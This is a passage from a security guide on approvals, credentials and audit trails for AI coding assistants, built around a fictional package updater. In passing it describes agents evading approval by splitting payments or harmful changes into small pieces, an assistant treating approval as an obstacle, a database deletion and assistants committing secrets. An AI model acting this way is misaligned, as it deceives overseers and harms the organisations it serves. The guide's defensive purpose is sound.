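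The simplest solution is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit. This is sound, but any later commit needs a new approval, so it doesn't suit standing permissions, such as a rule that always allows a certain deployment command. Binding such permissions to the authority set would have required a new approval on about one in ten of the commits Hossen studied.

An assistant should not decide which files an approval covers. Hossen asked Claude Code and Codex to choose the files, and 59 of 62 records covered every necessary file in the test workspace. Two of the other three covered a deployment but omitted all 42 files that described what it would create. The system that checks the approval should take the list of files from the deployment tool's own record of its inputs or from one that people have reviewed.

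For the fictional updater, each approval should apply to one commit and lapse if the assistant pushes another. The commit should also record the exact version and checksum of every package, because approving a commit does not control what an outside package registry supplies.

### Five hours of review a day

If a careful review of each of the updater's 20 daily pull requests takes 15 minutes, the load is:

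20 × 15 minutes = 300 minutes = 5 hours

Over a seven-day week this comes to 35 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. Approval prompts would add to that time. If each pull request took 50 actions, a prompt before each action would mean 1,000 prompts a day. If only 7.2 per cent of actions needed approval, as in OpenAI's example, there would still be 72 prompts a day, or about one every seven minutes over eight hours.

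A reviewer who cannot keep up may start approving changes without reading them. Code.mil calls this "compliance theater" and advises teams to compare the amount of review with the amount of AI output. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with generated code.

One remedy is for the organisation to ask for fewer approvals, by letting the updater work freely inside its sandbox and combining the 20 updates into four pull requests. But larger changes are harder to review, as 55 per cent of the surveyed developers reported. Removing prompts also helps only if the remaining ones cover the important actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) makes this point using simulated approval policies. In one of its scenarios, an agent avoids approval by splitting a payment into small pieces. An assistant could likewise spread a harmful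 change over several small pull requests.

Automated screening can handle far more actions than a person and does not tire. But it can miss some dangerous actions, and reviewers may check less carefully when they know a model has already screened an action. A model that reviews package updates is also exposed to prompt injection.

The third remedy is to match the review to the risk. Suppose four of the 20 daily updates add a new package, affect a security library or include an installation script. A person spends 15 minutes on each of these and three minutes on each of the other 16, after automated checks. Review time falls to 108 minutes a day. But someone has to define low risk, and an attacker can try to fit the definition, for example by making a malicious version of a familiar package look like a routine update. Waiting a few days before adopting new versions gives others time to discover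 such an attack but delays security fixes.

Matching review to risk is the best approach for the updater, whose commands should also run in a sandbox and be screened automatically. A person should still approve every merge, even if the review is brief, because merging low-risk updates automatically would move the updater to Level 5. If 108 minutes of review is still too much, the organisation should reduce the number of updates the assistant proposes each day.

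### Who may approve

Separation of duties means that no one person can both start a sensitive action and give it final approval. Whoever starts an assistant's task should therefore not be its only approver. That person wants the task finished and may have misunderstood the problem. A dishonest developer could also use the assistant to write a harmful change and then approve it as though someone else had proposed it.

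GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but it treats the organisation's app as the author of the fictional updater's pull requests. A developer who asks the updater to repair a package might therefore be able to approve the result. Requiring two approvals for tasks that a person starts would ensure that at least one other person reviews the change. Requiring two for every update would double the original review time to ten hours a day. For scheduled updates, one approver is enough if that person does not control the schedule or the assistant's instructions.

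Where an action needs a second person's approval, another AI assistant should not fill that role. OpenAI uses a separate model call to review actions because an assistant working on a task may treat the approval requirement as an obstacle. This separation helps, but both models may miss the same problem or follow the same hidden instruction. Only 21 per cent of the surveyed developers said they rely on another developer to review an agent's code, so requiring a second person would mean many teams have to change how they work.

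A very small team may not have a second qualified reviewer for every merge. It could let the developer who started the task approve the merge and require a colleague to approve the release. The colleague would need to see the assistant's changes separately from the rest of the release, and the build pipeline would have to withhold deployment credentials until the colleague approves the release.

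## How its credentials are issued, stored and replaced

The fictional updater's new token lasts one hour, so nobody can create one by hand and leave it in place for 90 days. An automated system has to issue a token for each run and deliver it to the right job, and the organisation has to protect whatever proves that the job is entitled to one.

### The life of a token

Suppose the daily run reaches a package in one of the three repositories. A token for that task goes through five stages:

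1. A small job that the assistant does not control requests a token for that one repository, and proves its right to ask with the GitHub App's private key.
2. GitHub checks the proof and issues a token with the app's permissions, or fewer if the job asked for fewer.
3. The job delivers the token to the assistant's environment, preferably without saving it in a file.
4. The assistant uses the token to push a branch and open a pull request.
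5. The token expires after an hour, and GitHub refuses any later request made with it.

A credential's use can also end through rotation, which replaces it with a new one, or revocation, which makes it stop working at once. Rotation does not always revoke the old credential, as the unauthorised Cline release showed.

The app's private key has no expiry date. Although each token lasts only one hour, anyone who copies the key can request new tokens for all three repositories until someone deletes the key from the app's settings. A separate job should therefore hold the key.

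*Securing non-human identities*, a post by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, separates three things an administrator has to manage. The principal is the person or program making a request, the credential is its proof of identity, and the policy sets what it may do. The post compares the credential to a passport and the policy to a visa. Rotation replaces only the credential, so it doesn't fix a policy that is too broad or that an intruder has altered.

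### Four ways to supply a credential

| Method | What the assistant can read | How long a stolen copy works | What the organisation still has to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored long-lived key | The key | Until someone revokes it | Every file and settings page with a copy |
| Key fetched from a vault | The key, once fetched | Until someone or the vault replaces it and revokes the old one | The vault, and the proof that opens it |
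| Short-lived token for each task | The token | Until it expires, often within an hour | The signing key or trust rule behind it |
| Broker that makes the call | No secret, unless a reply contains one | There is no copy in the assistant's environment | The broker, and its list of permitted calls |

Stored keys tend to keep working after people have forgotten them. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding secrets, searched a public collection of GitHub code completed in August 2025. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, it found 543,699 credentials that still worked, and the median one had been public for more than two years.

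A vault is a protected store that releases a secret only to a person or program that proves its identity. It reduces the number of copies and can record who fetched each secret. *1Password Credential Broker reduces secret sprawl through identity-based credential delivery* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 1Password, a password manager company, announced such a service in June. The service verifies a particular GitHub workflow, gives it an approved credential and logs the delivery. Although 1Password calls this a broker, the workflow still receives the secret, so an assistant running in that workflow could print it in a log or save it in a file.

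Short-lived tokens may remove the need for a stored key. The data platform Snowflake (2025) accepts temporary proofs of identity from cloud providers and GitHub Actions, as in the OpenID Connect exchange described earlier. The receiving system must support this, and many older services accept only a fixed key.

A broker that makes the call itself can keep such a key away from the assistant. The assistant sends its request without a credential, and the broker checks the destination and action against a list, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The broker that OpenAI recommends and the proxy in Anthropic's hosted Claude Code work roughly this way.

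The assistant can still misuse any call that the broker permits. If PocketOS had used a broker that forwarded every request to its hosting provider, the assistant could still have deleted the database. Some replies contain secrets, for example when a call creates a new key, so the broker has to block those calls or remove the secret from the reply. The broker also holds many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target.

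A short-lived token suits the fictional updater's access to GitHub, which already supports such tokens. If the organisation also has a private package registry that accepts only a fixed key, a broker should hold that key. If no broker supports the registry, a vault is the next best choice.

### Measuring exposure

A simple way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of repositories each one opens by the number of hours it works:

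exposure = repositories × hours

The original token covered 40 repositories for 90 days (2,160 hours), while the new one covers one repository for one hour. The harm from a theft also depends on what the attacker copies.

| What the attacker copies | Calculation | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| The original token, on its first day | 40 × 90 × 24 | 86,400 |
| One new token, when issued | 1 × 1 | 1 |
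| Every new token for 90 days | 20 × 90 × 1 | 1,800 |
| The app's private key, undetected for 90 days | 3 × 90 × 24 | 6,480 |

An attacker who copies one new token gets very little, but an attacker who stays inside the pipeline can copy each token as it arrives. This reduces the new tokens' advantage over the original token from a factor of 86,400 to a factor of 48. The private key gives access to more than all the tokens combined.

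These figures measure reach, not the chance of harm. An hour in a test project counts the same as an hour in the payment system, and reading code counts the same as deleting it. The figures also leave out the likelihood of theft. An attacker may need only a few minutes of access, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so cutting exposure from 86,400 to 1 does not make harm 86,400 times less likely. The calculation is most useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job, or for finding the credential that most needs attention.

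### Secrets that assistants save in files

Coding assistants sometimes copy credentials into new files, which a backup job does not normally do. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. Some rules contain a general pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm test`. Others contain the exact command, including any password or token in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example of a saved web request that contains the developer's access token.

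Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub repositories for this file from 1 to 3 November 2026, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1 per cent) contained a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, as iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports, and others included server logins and cloud keys.

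Apiiro then widened its search to older versions of the file, saved transcripts of assistant sessions, and a settings file that teams share deliberately. This brought the total to 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories, including the secrets from the narrower search.

To keep the file private, Claude Code adds its name to a list of files that Git, the version control program, ignores on that computer. It does this when it first creates the file. The list is not copied with the project, so it has no effect on a colleague's machine. It also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that in half the repositories the file had been exposed for at least 217 days.

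Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 affected repositories. In 539 of them (49 per cent), a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro concludes that Claude itself often commits the file. That is plausible, but the co-author line shows only that Claude took part in the commit. The developer may have asked Claude to commit everything in the folder, and a different commit may have added the secret.

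Two common scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, missed 558 and 479 of the 1,122 files respectively, and 215 files (19 per cent) got past both. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for recognisable key formats, while a password typed into a command may be an ordinary word. The true miss rate could be higher, because the 1,122 files include only secrets that Apiiro's method could find.

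Apiiro identified the credentials by their format and context, as Menow's *Claude Code* explains, and did not test whether they worked. Some may have been expired or harmless, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The study does not show that anyone misused the secrets. It also does not show what share of Claude Code users leak them, because it counted only files that had become public. The problem may be worse in private repositories, because GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets written into the code.

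GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, made its own count of leaks from these files and did test the credentials. According to Infobae, it found 31,088 distinct credentials that developers had uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, and 5,343 of them (17 per cent) worked when it detected them. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian does not know why they fell.

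In about 3,000 cases that GitGuardian reviewed, every secret was inside a rule with exactly the form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes, which suggests that Claude Code created the exposed files. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created them by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the ones it creates. He recommended auto mode instead of saved permission rules, but agreed with a reader that the same leak could happen there. Anthropic plans to try basic secret scanning and changes to auto mode.

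Developers can avoid the problem by approving patterns instead of exact commands, and by having commands read a secret from a named variable so the secret's value never appears in the command text. An organisation can also refuse any push that contains the file. GitLab offers such a rule but warns that it checks only newly added files, so a team has to remove existing copies first. The fictional organisation could add the file to the push rule that already protects its workflow folder. That rule will not catch secrets in the other places Apiiro found them, including assistants' memory files and handover notes.

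### The GitHub campaign of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using stolen GitHub tokens to collect more credentials from build pipelines. The targets included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot, but the attack did not depend on a coding assistant. Aikido Security counted 4,837 hijacked accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), while the Russian-language report *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) gives 4,833.

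Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that StepSecurity, another security company, found that GitHub had issued some of the tokens to an app from the hosting company Fly.io. The tokens let the app act for users who had approved the connection and perhaps forgotten it.

The attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request in each of 61,764 repositories to test whether the stolen token could write there. About one in six of these pull requests went to a repository that the hijacked account did not own but could change. In some repositories, the attacker then changed the pipeline to run a script that copied secrets and sent them away. The attacker usually reversed the change within minutes and deleted the record of the run, so a repository that looks normal today may still have had its secrets stolen.

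SafeDep, a third security company, had found malicious changes in 8,093 repositories by early on 12 November. Aikido first confirmed that the script had run in at least 1,806 repositories, then raised its count to about 1,970 confirmed runs. The two companies' figures differ partly because a malicious change does not always run. SafeDep checked only the main branches of public projects, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), so the real total may be larger.

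The script could also turn brief access into permanent access. Where a pipeline had permission to sign in to a cloud provider, the script could exchange the pipeline's temporary token for a cloud session. With enough rights in that session, it could make three kinds of lasting change:

- It could create new long-lived AWS keys.
- It could change an AWS role, a set of permissions that programs can borrow, so that any AWS account could use it.
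- It could add a rule to an application in Microsoft's Azure cloud that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored password.

The last two changes alter the provider's rules about whom to trust, which Hutchings and colleagues would call policy. They create no secret that the owner could replace, so the intruder could still sign in even if the organisation replaced every password and key it owns. Help Net Security says that someone has to find and remove these rules in every cloud account connected to the affected workflows.

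The campaign also shows that a token that expires in minutes gives little protection if its holder can use it to create a key that never expires. A pipeline that deploys software rarely needs to create keys or change trust rules, so its cloud role should not have those rights. An administrator should make such changes separately, and every new key or trust rule should trigger an alert.

An earlier attack, in September 2025, was easier to contain. Attackers changed workflows to steal tokens for publishing on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. PyPI (2025) invalidated all the affected tokens, told the maintainers, and found no sign that the attackers had used them there. PyPI could handle most of the response itself because it had issued the tokens and could check their use. No single organisation could do the same for the November campaign, which reached GitHub, several cloud providers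 and many other services.

In more than 100 repositories, the November attacker put the new script into workflow files left by GhostAction, a separate campaign from October. The owners had apparently not cleaned up after that intrusion.

### What to do after a suspected leak

The fictional organisation might learn of a leaked credential through a scanner, an outside researcher or a strange pull request. It should act before it knows whether anyone has used the credential.

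1. Stop the assistant. Cancel its running jobs, pause its schedule and suspend its app. Copy the logs and any temporary machine's contents to a place that the assistant and its credentials cannot reach.
2. Revoke the credential through the system that issued it, along with every other secret the same job could read. Then try the old credential and confirm that the system refuses it. Close any sessions opened with it, because some continue after the original credential stops working.
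3. Find what the credential created. Search the logs and current settings of each connected system for new keys, accounts, trust rules, pipeline files and software releases, and remove any that nobody can explain.
4. Replace the credential from a clean machine. Give the new one only the access that the task needs, and store it somewhere other than where the old one leaked.
5. Check history and copies. Look for the secret in earlier commits, copied repositories, published packages, container images and session transcripts.

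Apiiro advises developers to rotate every credential a leaked file has ever held before cleaning up. Deleting the file is a poor first step because Git keeps earlier versions and other people may have copies. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single public container image. Revoking such a token makes every copy useless at once, whereas a clean-up could not reliably find them all.

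The organisation searches for new keys and trust rules before replacing the leaked key, because an intruder who still has access to the pipeline could steal the replacement too. The service stops until the search is finished, which for the updater means a few late package updates. If a live payment system uses the leaked key, the organisation may have to issue a replacement within minutes and search afterwards. It should deliver that replacement by a separate route and expect to change it again when the search ends.

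Issuers can sometimes complete the second step, revocation, before the owner notices the leak. Cloudflare automatically revokes its own tokens when GitHub finds them in a public repository, according to Hutchings and colleagues. If the repository is private, GitHub only notifies the customer. Automatic revocation depends on a scanner recognising the token, so it offers little help with a database password inside a saved command. The owner must still complete the rest of the procedure, including finding out what anyone did with the token while it worked.

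Narrow permissions limit the damage from a leaked key and shorten the investigation. If the updater's private key leaks, the team has to delete it, revoke any tokens already issued with it, and then search three repositories for unexpected branches, pull requests and comments. The original token allowed changes to pipelines and settings in up to 40 repositories, so a leak would have required a much larger search.

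### Routine rotation and outages

Regular rotation limits how long a stolen key works if nobody notices the theft. If an organisation replaces a key every 90 days and revokes the old one, a copy stolen at a random moment works for 45 days on average. A shorter interval reduces that time but creates more opportunities for mistakes.

Most outages from rotation happen because a program still has the old key when that key stops working. The owner may have forgotten a copy in a rarely used script, or several jobs may share one key without anyone knowing. A program may also need to restart before it can use a new key. Fastly's *Managing agent keys using HashiCorp Vault* describes this last case for a firewall product whose "agents" are ordinary monitoring programs, not AI. The vault replaces the key and restarts the program, which causes a brief interruption, so Fastly recommends rotating keys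 during a maintenance window.

Keeping the old and new keys valid together for a short time avoids many of these failures. Fastly's *Managing agent keys* has the administrator create a new key and make it primary while the old key still exists. The administrator can then check that nothing uses the old key before revoking it. This overlap suits only routine rotation, because after a suspected leak it would give the intruder more time.

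The fictional organisation could use the following schedule:

| Credential | Routine replacement | What could fail |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | A new one for each task | A task that takes more than an hour |
| App's private key | Every 90 days, and when anyone who could read it leaves | Every run, because the updater could not get a token |
| Package registry key, held by the broker | Every 90 days | Package downloads, and any other job that shares the key |
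| Model vendor's key | Every 90 days | The assistant itself |

The 90-day interval is a judgement and has not been proven optimal. A team that cannot rotate a key without an outage should find out which programs use it before shortening the interval, which would otherwise only cause more outages. Short-lived tokens remove most of this work where the receiving system supports them, but they make every run depend on the token service. If that service fails, the assistant stops within an hour.

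A team that replaces a key every quarter also knows which programs use it and how long the change takes, so it can revoke the key quickly if it leaks.

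## What record it leaves and how to audit it

Revoking a leaked key stops further use, but finding out what someone already did with it requires records made at the time. One assistant task can leave records on the developer's machine, on the code platform, in the build pipeline and on the model vendor's servers, and some of those records disappear within days.

### The records of one task

The table covers a task on GitHub, done either by GitHub's hosted agent or by Claude Code on a laptop.

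| Record | Location and lifetime | Who can change or delete it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | An issue or comment, with no stated expiry; a typed prompt appears only in the session | Its author and the repository's maintainers | Instructions the assistant picked up from other text |
| Model's session | GitHub for the hosted agent; the laptop for Claude Code, for 30 days by default | The developer, on a laptop | What reviewers did later |
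| Commands | The session, and the pipeline's log if the assistant ran there | As for the session or pipeline run | Often, what the scripts behind a command did |
| Credentials used | GitHub's audit log, for 180 days | Customers can read and copy it but not edit it | Use of the same credentials on other companies' systems |
| Commits | The repository, with no stated expiry | Anyone allowed to rewrite the branch's history | The commands and files behind the change |
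| Reviews | The pull request, and the audit log for 180 days | Maintainers can dismiss an approval | Whether the reviewer read the change |
| Pipeline runs | The code platform, for a period the organisation can set | People with write access can delete a run | Activity outside the job |
| Releases | The code platform or a package store | Whoever has publishing rights | Who reviewed the code inside |

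Enterprise owners can view the last 180 days of agent activity in GitHub's audit log, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, a study of vendors' documents, report that Git events, which include copying a repository and pushing to it, are kept for only seven days. An investigator who learns of a stolen token after two weeks may therefore be unable to tell whether someone used it to copy private code. *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, a blog post by the vendor Cantina, reports that the log also leaves out prompts that people send to Copilot on their own machines.

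Those prompts are in the session record, whose location depends on the product. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* describes a log for the hosted agent that shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used. Copilot's command-line tool copies sessions to the user's GitHub account by default, but it does this for business customers only if an administrator has allowed it.

Claude Code saves its sessions as unencrypted text on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic, the developer can shorten this period to one day, switch the transcripts off, or delete a whole project's transcripts with one command. The transcripts are therefore weak evidence in an investigation of that developer. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company keeps its own copy of commercial customers' data for 30 days, or not at all for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

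GitHub lets enterprises that manage their users' accounts centrally collect prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot products (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). They can stream the data continuously to their own log system or request the last 48 hours. A company that had not turned on streaming cannot request the sessions from an incident it discovers more than 48 hours later.

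An organisation should continuously copy these records to somewhere the assistant can't reach, whichever product it uses. If it waits until after an incident, an intruder may already have deleted them, as the attacker in November's GitHub campaign usually did.

### Nine fields that link the records

To connect these records, an auditor needs at least nine pieces of information about each action. In the fictional organisation, suppose a developer asks the package updater to repair one package:

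| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The developer who asked for the repair | The job that requests the token |
| Assistant | package-updater | The same job |
| Model version | The vendor's full identifier for the model | The session |
| Task | Task 4127, with a link to the issue | The job that requests the token |
| Credential identifier | A hash of the token | The audit log |
| Action | Opened a pull request | The audit log |
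| Target | The repository, branch and commit | The audit log and the repository |
| Time | Date and time in UTC | Every record |
| Approval | Two reviewers, and the commit they approved | The pull request |

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a token's number, scopes and hash among the fields of log entries. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes. An investigator can use the hash to find every logged action that used a leaked token, without the log containing the token itself.

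GitHub's audit log can also include a session identifier, but Farrag and Saber found it listed for only one event type, opening a pull request. For streamed session records, GitHub lists fields for the user and the time, among others, but no separate field for the session identifier or model name. An auditor may have to search the record's text for the identifier and model name, or match records by user and time.

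The fictional organisation can avoid much of this work by using the small job that requests the updater's tokens. That job can identify who or what started the task, and the assistant doesn't control it. The job can create a task number and save it with the person's name and the token's hash. The assistant should include the number in its commits and pull requests. If the assistant omits the number or gets it wrong, auditors can still use the hash to find the right task.

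The model version is easy to leave out of the record, because a vendor may change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. GitLab notes that US defence rules also require a record of the models used.

### What a commit's labels prove

Git takes a commit's author field from settings on the machine that creates the commit, and anyone can type a different name there. A co-author line is ordinary text at the end of the commit message. Git does not verify either identity.

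Vendors use these labels in opposite ways. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that the hosted agent appears as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each commit message also links to the session log. Farrag and Saber report that Claude Code instead adds itself as a co-author, in a line that names the model and that users can remove. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some agents use other wording, such as "Generated by: Claude", or vary the capitalisation. A search for one exact phrase will therefore miss some of their commits.

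Labels that attribute a commit to an agent are easy to forge. In *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a developer copied the identity details from one of Copilot's commits to make a new commit look like Copilot's. The forgery had no "Verified" badge, but Copilot's agent could not sign its own commits at the time either. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent now signs every commit, so a missing badge is now a useful warning that a commit attributed to Copilot may be forged.

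A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence than a name. The signer creates it with a private key, and the platform checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed the commit and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who asked for the change or whether the assistant was following a hostile instruction. If an assistant on a laptop can use the developer's signing key, its commits will have the developer's valid signature.

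Missing labels can hide most of an assistant's work. Language models made all 2,778 commits in a mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026). Only 788 commits (28 per cent) named an agent as author or co-author, and the rest looked like human work. Early sessions used the default Git credentials on the developers' machines, and the project set up separate identities for its agents only later.

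Software cannot reliably restore the missing labels. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the labels from about 2.7 million commits, 5.9 per cent of them made by agents, and tested whether detectors could still recognise the agents' commits. The most precise detector found half of them, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. At those rates, it would flag 88 of every 1,000 commits, including 29 of the 59 made by agents.

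The detectors relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10, so a developer could make detection much harder by asking for short messages. Some commits labelled human may have come from agents that left no label, so the detectors may have been right more often than measured. Detectors could help a team choose which commits to examine, but the team would still need to label commits as they are made.

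### What signed build records prove

Signed build records connect a release to the code it came from. in-toto is a framework for making signed statements about the steps in producing software. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and records a claim about it, such as that a certain pipeline built it from a certain commit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that uses these statements and defines levels of protection against tampering.

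A customer can check a build record in three steps:

1. Calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the record.
2. Check that a trusted build platform signed the record.
3. Check that the repository and build instructions are the expected ones.

These checks could have helped against the unauthorised Cline release. If whoever published it built it outside Cline's own pipeline, an installer that required a record from that pipeline would have rejected it. The checks would not have caught the malicious Amazon Q extension, because Amazon's official pipeline built it from Amazon's official repository.

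SLSA's current version, 1.2, adds levels for how code enters a repository. At Level 1, the team uses version control. At Level 2, the platform preserves the history and issues tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer cannot be one of the two trusted persons. However, an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception if no one person can change the robot's identity or code. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. This condition is too weak for an AI assistant, because a stranger's release note can change what the assistant does without changing its code. The fictional organisation should not give its package updater this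 exception.

Farrag and Saber argue that in-toto and SLSA records prove that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. A SLSA Level 4 record comes closer to proving review than this suggests, because the platform must have required two people to agree, but it doesn't prove that either of them understood the change.

### The missing record of human checking

Farrag and Saber examined whether any record shows that a person has checked an assistant's work. They archived 121 items. Eighteen were policy documents from seven providers, and the rest were GitHub's pages on its platform controls and the documentation for four products: GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Claude Code, Cursor, and Cognition's Devin.

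They divided a change into nine events: task assignment, plan approval, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merging and deployment. For each event, they tried to establish who may act, whose name appears in the record, who must check the work and what record remains. They also noted who is responsible for the output under the provider's terms.

Several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the output, but none of the records described in the collected documents shows that the user did so. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether it was an approval or a comment. Similarly, GitHub's button for letting the pipeline run an agent's code works whether or not the person clicking it has read the code.

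GitHub's terms also differ between customers. Individual users must review, test and validate output, while the three documents GitHub publishes for volume-licence customers contain no such duty, though general law may still impose one. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a product that evaluates pull requests and can approve them.

The four products differ most clearly at the merge:

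| Product | Documented position |
|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request |
| Claude Code | Auto mode blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries it; outside auto mode, the documentation only advises review |
| Cursor | An agent can approve pull requests up to a risk level the customer sets |
| Devin | The documentation recommends human review, but Devin's interface offers merging and automatic merging |

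GitHub has since moved closer to Cursor's position. On 1 September, it announced that administrators can let Copilot's reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a pull request requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

Farrag and Saber also classified eighteen control mechanisms, of which fifteen stop the work until a check takes place. Customers can switch thirteen of those fifteen on or off, or may be able to bypass them. Vendors state the default setting for only six, so a security officer has to test the others.

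A second person repeated part of the classification without seeing the first set of answers. The two coders agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a mechanism forces a check, and on 11 of 12 about whether a person performs it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. With so few decisions, the true values could be much lower. Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own work. The second coder could not find the quoted rule in the archive because the page had failed to download.

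The study originally included eight claims that the documents did not cover a particular point, and later readers refuted five of them. Four concerned Claude Code at approval, merging and deployment, and Devin at deployment. A reader who went through each vendor's full set of pages found the controls that had been reported missing on two pages the first coding had not cited. The fifth concerned Cursor. The other three claims held up, one of them only after a correction.

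This record matters because the study's main finding is also a claim that something is missing. Readers have since gone through the relevant pages in full, so the finding is more reliable than the original eight claims, but another document could still overturn it. The study also covers what vendors publish, not what teams do. For evidence from practice, Farrag and Saber cite a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests. Of those that people merged, 15.4 per cent showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5 per cent showed no visible interaction.

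### An audit of one release

Suppose an auditor at the fictional organisation picks a 90-day-old release from one of the three package repositories. The organisation signs its build records and saves the nine fields.

1. The auditor calculates the hash of the released file and finds the build record with the same hash. The record identifies the commit and the pipeline that produced the file.
2. The auditor lists the pull requests merged since the previous release and picks one from package-updater.
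3. The pull request shows that two people approved the final commit, as the organisation requires when a person starts the task.
4. The audit log entry for opening the pull request gives the time and the token's hash.
5. The token job's record links that hash to task 4127 and to the developer who asked for the repair.
6. The auditor opens the developer's original issue and confirms that the change matches the request.

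If the daily schedule had started the task, the trail would end with the schedule's owner in the organisation's register of assistants.

The auditor can do less of this as time passes. After 90 days, a session kept only on a laptop or by Anthropic under its standard terms would normally be gone. After seven months, GitHub's audit log entry would be gone too. The pull request page on GitHub also shows who approved the change and does not expire with the log, so Farrag and Saber's conclusion that the published record could not show by then who had endorsed the change is too strong for most pull requests. But the link from the token to the task would survive only in the organisation's own copy.

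Even with every record intact, the auditor could not answer some questions:

- Did either reviewer examine the new package's code, or did they only click "approve"?
- Did the named developer write the request, or did another person or an assistant use the developer's login? Claude Code, for example, posts replies to reviewers from the developer's own account, with only a label in the text to distinguish them.
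- Why did the assistant choose this version of the package? The session may show which release notes it read, but the model's own explanation is weak evidence, as in the PocketOS case.
- Did anyone copy the token and use it on a system whose logs the organisation cannot see?

### Periodic checks

An audit of one release tests the whole trail but covers very little of the assistant's work. Three regular checks cover more of it.

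The first check is for unused rights. Each quarter, the team compares the app's permissions and repositories with those the updater has used, and removes any it cannot justify. To check read access, the team has to collect Git events at least once a week, before GitHub deletes them. The owner should confirm each removal, in case the updater needs that right only rarely.

An automated daily check can look for actions outside the task. For the updater, warning signs include a token hash with no task number, an action after the job has ended, an attempt to push to someone else's branch, and a change to files unrelated to packages. The last sign will produce some false alarms, because a new package version sometimes requires changes to the code that uses it.

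The third check, for merges without independent review, should run every month. For each merge, a script ignores approvals from the person who started the task, from an AI reviewer, or from before the final commit. It reports every merge with no approval left and every merge where an administrator bypassed the rules. This checks whether the separation of duties described earlier was followed in practice, since the platform's settings may have changed during the month.

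The script should check every merge. The updater produces about 600 pull requests a month. If the team merged them all and six lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 60 would miss all six about 53 per cent of the time. It is more useful for people to read a small sample of the approved changes and look for problems the reviewers should have caught.

All three checks depend on a complete log. The team should regularly perform a harmless action with the updater's account and confirm that all nine fields appear. The team should search for the updater by its app name, because GitHub's filter for Copilot will not find it. On GitLab, agents' commits enter the same audit log as other activity, and GitLab says that a customer's monitoring system can filter them as AI activity.

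### How much of a session to keep

A full session recording can show which files an assistant read, which commands failed and what text it saw before it made a mistake. The other records rarely include these details. But a full recording takes up storage, exposes private information and may contain secrets.

Storing one assistant's records costs little. At the earlier estimate of 1,000 actions a day, with one request to the model and one response per action, it produces 2,000 records a day. GitHub limits each streamed record to 1 MB, so these would take up at most 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. GitHub truncates longer records and marks them as incomplete, so the longest exchanges may be missing some text.

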